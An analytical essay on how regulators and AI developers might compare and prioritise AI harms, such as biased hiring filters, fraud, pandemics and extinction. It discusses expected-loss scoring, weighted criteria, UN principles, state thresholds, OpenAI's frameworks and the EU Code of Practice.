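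The chance that one project prevents extinction is much smaller than the chance of extinction itself. Suppose a $1 million grant would remove one-millionth of the yearly risk. Its chance of preventing extinction that year is 1 in 10 billion, so it would prevent an expected 0.8 deaths among people now alive. That is $1.25 million per death prevented, well below the official value of $14.2 million, so the grant is worthwhile even if the assessor gives no weight to future people. An assessor who ignored every project with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference would reject each of a million such grants, even though together they would remove the whole risk.

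The paradox applies to projects with far smaller chances. A project with a 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing extinction prevents less than one ten-billionth of an expected death among people now alive, so its supporters can justify it only by multiplying that chance by an astronomical number of future lives.

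## One score, or several axes kept apart

An assessor who accepts the official American value of $14.2 million per death can give each of the four cases a single score, its expected loss in dollars per year. The last column shows how a regulator would split $100 million in proportion to those scores.

| Case | Expected loss per year | Share of a $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| A. Biased filter | $40 million | $350 |
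| B. Fraud | $3 billion | $26,000 |
| C. Pandemic | $71 billion | $620,000 |
| D. Extinction | $11.4 trillion | $99.4 million |

Few regulators would adopt this budget, and critics of single scores object to it for several reasons. Most of these objections have good replies, but not all of the replies support using a single score.

### Objections to a single score

The ranking depends on value judgements that the table does not show: putting a price on a death, counting only people alive now, and treating a biased rejection as lost pay and nothing more. At $10,000 per death, a rate that one boundary of Saeri and colleagues' scale implies, the fraud would rank above the pandemic. Defenders of scoring reply that any way of choosing between the harms involves such judgements, and that a formula lets others inspect them. This is right if the assessor publishes the weights and shows how the ranking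 changes with them, but otherwise it is more honest to list the ratings separately.

A single score also allows rights to be traded against other people's gains. Suppose the filter in case A saves employers $50 million a year in recruitment costs. After subtracting the applicants' $40 million in losses, the assessor finds a net gain of $10 million and concludes that the discrimination is worthwhile. But a right not to be turned down for one's ethnicity does not protect people if it can be overridden whenever others gain enough. The best answer is to limit how the score is used. The law can forbid discrimination however much it saves, and inspectors can still use a score to decide which of two unlawful filters to deal with first. Applicants affected by the second filter then wait longer for protection because other people's losses were larger. This is uncomfortable, but unavoidable when a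 regulator has too few inspectors to deal with both filters at once.

Scores give more weight to harms that are easy to count. In the table, the wrong of discrimination counts as zero because nobody has priced it. An assessor can still test the ranking by working out how large the missing harm would have to be to change it. The filter's harm would equal the fraud's only if each of the 20,000 rejections did a further $148,000 of harm. Anyone who finds that figure implausibly high can keep the ranking without pricing the discrimination. This test helps less with a stolen election, because people disagree so widely about how bad one is that the missing harm could exceed almost any break-even figure. It is then better to describe the harm in words beside the score than to enter a zero.

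Extinction far outweighs the other harms if the assessor includes it, so some critics want to leave it out as speculative. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this, arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year is also far higher than the tiny probabilities that make expected loss paradoxical.

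The rule for dividing the budget causes most of the swamping. A regulator should spend the next dollar where it prevents the most harm, which need not be on the largest risk. Suppose a $1 million audit would halve the filter's damage, preventing $20 million of losses. The grant described earlier, which removes one-millionth of the yearly extinction risk for $1 million, would prevent 0.8 expected deaths, worth $11.4 million, so the audit comes first. After a few audits there may be little left to fix, while more such grants may still be available, so most of the money could still go to reducing extinction risk. An assessor who gives full weight to future people would put the grant first.

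### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does, which suits the companies responsible for them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American.

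In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. The second experiment added separate questions about how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant it would be, because Hoes and Gilardi suspected that "capability" mixed likelihood and impact.

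The table shows the main effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. A P-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so they also calculated adjusted P-values.

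| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
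| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised concern about existential harm, although the evidence was weaker when participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale. Only one result in the table suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. But participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, and the longer list of present harms might have reminded people why those harms mattered.

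This is good evidence that starting to worry about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about discrimination. It is much weaker evidence about budgets, because a participant can rate both harms 9 out of 10 but a ministry has to divide its money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could test the effect on budgets more directly by asking participants to divide a fixed sum, or by comparing what agencies spent before and after warnings about extinction became common.

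In the third experiment, participants considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm but rated their impact about the same. Some may have doubted that the existential scenarios would be so bad. But someone who rates job losses at 8 on a scale that stops at 10 has hardly any room to express how much worse extinction would be.

### Who sets the levels

The people who design severity scales are seldom those most affected by the harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether existential risk should count as the most important AI risk, and associates that view with wealthy parties in the global North. It quotes one of its own authors, who accuses these parties of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that has already happened. The criticism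 also applies to severity scales. Saeri and colleagues recruited most of their experts from Europe and North America, and no rejected applicants took part in rating "systemic" discrimination as Minor.

Designers can address this by consulting more people. The Global Burden of Disease researchers surveyed the public in several countries about how bad different illnesses are, and HUDERIA's assessors consult affected groups before settling their ratings. A published scale also gives those groups something specific to dispute. But nobody can consult the future generations who would lose most from extinction, and a survey that follows the majority may underrate a harm that falls on a minority. Keeping the axes apart doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to decide what counts as grave.

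The most general reply to these objections is that every budget already implies a comparison, so refusing to make one openly only hides it. If a regulator sends 38 of its 40 inspectors to employers and two to AI laboratories without recording why, nobody can challenge the reasons. This is a strong argument for stating reasons, but it doesn't show that they have to be expressed as a single number. HUDERIA calls for ratings on all four axes without prescribing a formula, and there are several ways to reach a decision from such ratings.

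### Ranking only the clear cases

The most cautious procedure ranks one harm above another only if the first is at least as bad on every axis and worse on at least one. Decision theorists call this dominance. It requires only the order of the harms on each axis, not weights for trading one axis off against another.

| Axis | A. Filter | B. Fraud | C. Pandemic | D. Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
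| Gravity | 4th | 3rd | Joint worst | Joint worst |
| Breadth | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | Worst |
| Irreversibility | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | Worst |
| Probability | Joint highest | Joint highest | 3rd | 4th |

Extinction is worse than the filter on three axes but much less likely, so the procedure ranks neither above the other. It leaves the other five pairs unordered too. Even the fraud, with losses 75 times as large as the filter's, doesn't outrank it, because a bank can refund money more easily than an employer can restore a missed career.

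Every added axis makes a clear ranking less likely. If two harms differ on *n* unrelated axes, the chance that one is worse on every axis is 2 × (1/2)^*n*, which is one in two for two axes and one in eight for four. A clear ranking is even less likely for the four cases, because the most severe harms are also the least probable.

An assessor can rank more pairs by merging two axes. Multiplying breadth by probability gives the expected number of people harmed in a year, which is 20,000 for the filter, 300,000 for the fraud, 5,000 for the pandemic and 800,000 for extinction. If this number replaces both axes, extinction outranks the other three, but those three still can't be ranked against each other. Merging the axes also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion deaths as equivalent to 800,000 certain deaths, and people disagree about whether these are equivalent.

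Dominance is more useful for comparing similar harms. Suppose one hiring filter rejects more people than another and harms each of them more, and the two are equally likely to go wrong and equally hard to put right. An inspector can then deal with the first filter first without deciding how much each axis matters.

### The most severe first

Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies that can't address all their human rights harms at once should begin with the most severe, or with those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. According to the commentary, severity is relative to the company's other harms. A company therefore compares only its own harms with each other and doesn't need a scale that covers all harms.

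This works well for a company that sells only hiring software, because its list includes Case A but not the pandemic. The company might begin with applicants for first jobs, since the experience they are missing gets harder to make up each month, and turn later to applicants who soon found equivalent work.

The developer of a general-purpose model could have all four cases on its list. It would rank extinction first and the pandemic second. The order of the other two is unclear, because the fraud is more severe but the filter's harm becomes harder to undo over time, and the principle doesn't specify which should count for more.

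The United Nations principle gives probability only a small role, so the developer would put extinction first at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and might have to do the same at 1 in 10 billion. Ranking by severity alone can therefore let extinction crowd out the other harms, just as ranking by expected loss can. The effect is milder in practice because a company that puts extinction first is still responsible for its other impacts, and once a team is working on extinction, additional staff may do more good elsewhere. The principle does not help the company decide when they would.

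### Scoring with visible weights

Weighted multi-criteria scoring produces a single number but still shows the rating on each axis. The assessor rates each harm from 0 to 100 on every axis, multiplies each rating by the weight of its axis, and adds the results. The invented ratings below use logarithmic scales for breadth, from one person to 8 billion, and for probability, from 1 in a million a year to certainty. The ratings for gravity and irreversibility are rough judgements.

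| Case | Gravity | Breadth | Irreversibility | Probability | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% on probability, 10% on each other axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biased filter | 10 | 43 | 40 | 100 | 48.3 | 79.3 |
| B. Fraud | 25 | 55 | 20 | 100 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| C. Pandemic | 100 | 68 | 80 | 50 | 74.5 | 59.8 |
| D. Extinction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 83.3 | 53.1 |

Extinction ranks first when all four axes have equal weight and last when probability has 70% of the weight. If the other three axes share the remaining weight equally, the ranking changes when probability has about half of the total, where all four cases score between 65 and 67. Two officials who disagree about the ranking can therefore trace their dispute to the weight on probability rather than to the facts, though they may still not resolve it.

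The meaning of a weight depends on the range of its scale. Breadth covers almost ten factors of ten here, and probability covers six. With equal weights, ten times as many victims adds about 2.5 points, but ten times the probability adds about 4.2, so an assessor who chose equal weights to treat the two equally has favoured probability. The British government's *Multi-criteria Analysis* manual (2009) describes a remedy called swing weighting, in which people set each weight by how much a move from the bottom of that scale to the top would matter to them.

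Adding probability to the other ratings also gives absurd results at the extremes. An extinction that could never happen would get 0 for probability and 100 for everything else. With equal weights, it would score 75, half a point above the pandemic.

Multiplying severity by probability avoids this but makes the filter look 3,100 times as important as extinction. The three severity ratings average 31 for the filter and 100 for extinction, and multiplying these averages by the probabilities gives 31 and 0.01. This happens because a scale from 0 to 100 makes extinction only about three times as severe as a biased filter. To multiply properly, the assessor has to measure severity in proportion to the harm, which leads back to expected loss and its exchange rates.

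With weighted scoring, the design of the scale can determine the ranking, as it can with the risk matrices that Cox criticised. Weighted scoring is safer for comparing harms of roughly similar size, such as several kinds of fraud, or for finding out which value judgement a group disagrees about.

### Thresholds in American state law

A threshold avoids most comparisons between harms by sending them to different processes. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, whereas New York's RAISE Act concerns only catastrophic harm from the most capable systems. A civil-rights office can therefore handle biased filters and a specialised office can handle pathogens, without either having to rank one against the other.

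California's SB 53, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces as the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, required more than 100 people. New York's threshold changed in the same way. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still gave it as 100 deaths.

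New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's figures, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two laws now define catastrophic risk identically. An outbreak that killed 75 people would have fallen below New York's earlier thresholds but would exceed the current ones.

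To qualify in California, an incident must meet the numerical thresholds and involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The fraud in case B causes three times the required financial damage, but it doesn't qualify because it consists of 300,000 separate thefts and human criminals direct them. The pandemic qualifies if a model gave expert-level help with the pathogen, and extinction qualifies if it happened in one of the listed ways.

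### What developers track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a higher threshold. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm |
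| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could reach the level defined above |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a risk has to pass every test, so a very high rating on one can't make up for failure on another. Three kinds of capability passed in the 2025 version: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the framework's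 "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The biased filter fails on severity, and it isn't net new, because employers had biased software before 2021. The fraud would take 67 years to do $200 billion of damage. The pandemic passes, and OpenAI's description of the Critical biological level mentions millions of deaths. Extinction passes only if it could result from something OpenAI can identify and test. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. This is a serious gap for extinction, since one reason to fear highly capable systems is that they might do harm in ways nobody has thought of. But a company can't test for a danger nobody can describe, so the gap calls for general precautions such as close monitoring rather than another category.

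OpenAI also excludes persuasion, saying that these risks don't meet its criteria and that many need society-wide solutions. It deals with them through its rules against using its products for political campaigns and through investigations of misuse. A stolen election could fall outside the criteria because it might do lasting damage to a country without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

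OpenAI uses a lower threshold for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, uses California's limits of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 900 people would count under this framework but fall short of the "thousands" in the company's other one. The legal framework also includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI describes its methods for assessing manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

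Another developer, Anthropic, has described an approach without a numerical threshold. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) covers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on individual autonomy. For each, Anthropic considers factors such as likelihood, scale, the people affected, duration and how much the technology contributes to the harm. The last factor would have helped in the Delphi study, where some experts seemed to attribute the entire cost of a trade war to AI. The approach can cover all four cases, with a separate policy for catastrophic risks. But Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the approach isn't a formal grading system, so an outsider can't use it to work out whether a widespread fraud would take priority over a rarer physical danger.

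### Thresholds that include rights

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes systemic risk by its characteristics rather than by a number of deaths or dollars. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the firms and people that use a model. Contributing characteristics include speed, cascading effects, difficulty of reversal, and the potential for a few actors or events to cause disproportionate harm. Developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

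The pandemic clearly qualifies under the Code, and extinction would qualify through loss of control or weapons. The fraud might qualify if a developer judged that its model made large-scale fraud much easier. An ordinary hiring filter would not, but the AI Act covers hiring software separately as a high-risk use. Because the Code doesn't use numbers, it can include harm to rights and elections, but developers also have more room to decide that a risk isn't significant.

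Deepika Raman and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They proposed thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, placing discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption alongside weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous models, manipulation and deception. Under this approach, discrimination can be intolerable without first being converted into deaths or dollars. They recommended "good, not perfect" thresholds because the harm could happen before precise data are available. They also called for margins of safety and for different groups to deliberate about where the thresholds should be, which partly answers the complaint about who sets the levels.

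| Rule | A. Filter | B. Fraud | C. Pandemic | D. Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No | No | Yes, with expert-level help from a model | Only in one of the listed ways |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | No | Yes | Only through a tracked capability |
| EU Code of Practice | No; separate high-risk rules | Possibly | Yes | Yes, through loss of control or weapons |
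| Berkeley recommendations | Possibly, as discrimination | Possibly, as socioeconomic disruption | Yes, as a biological weapon | Possibly, through weapons or autonomy |

### Just below the line

Any numerical threshold treats similar harms differently. In California and New York, an attack that kills 51 people is above the threshold, while one that kills 50 and injures nobody else is below it. Ten unconnected incidents of that size would kill 500 people, and all of them would fall below the threshold. This matters less if another competent office handles the smaller harms. OpenAI says that its wider safety measures address many harms too small for the Preparedness Framework, and a ban on discrimination applies regardless of the number of victims.

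The fraud is in a worse position because it is too dispersed for the catastrophic-risk laws to cover, and a police force or consumer office that receives a few hundred complaints may see only a tiny part of it. One remedy is to make an office responsible for adding up each kind of harm every year, including harm that didn't cross any threshold.

Thresholds also leave whoever funds the different processes to compare the harms. Suppose a legislature gives $20 million to an office for catastrophic risk and $5 million to one that investigates discriminatory software. The officials in each office can use their own scale and never compare cases A and C, but the legislators did so when they divided the money. They could defend the split by showing what each office would achieve with another $1 million, even if one result is measured in expected deaths and the other in applicants treated fairly.
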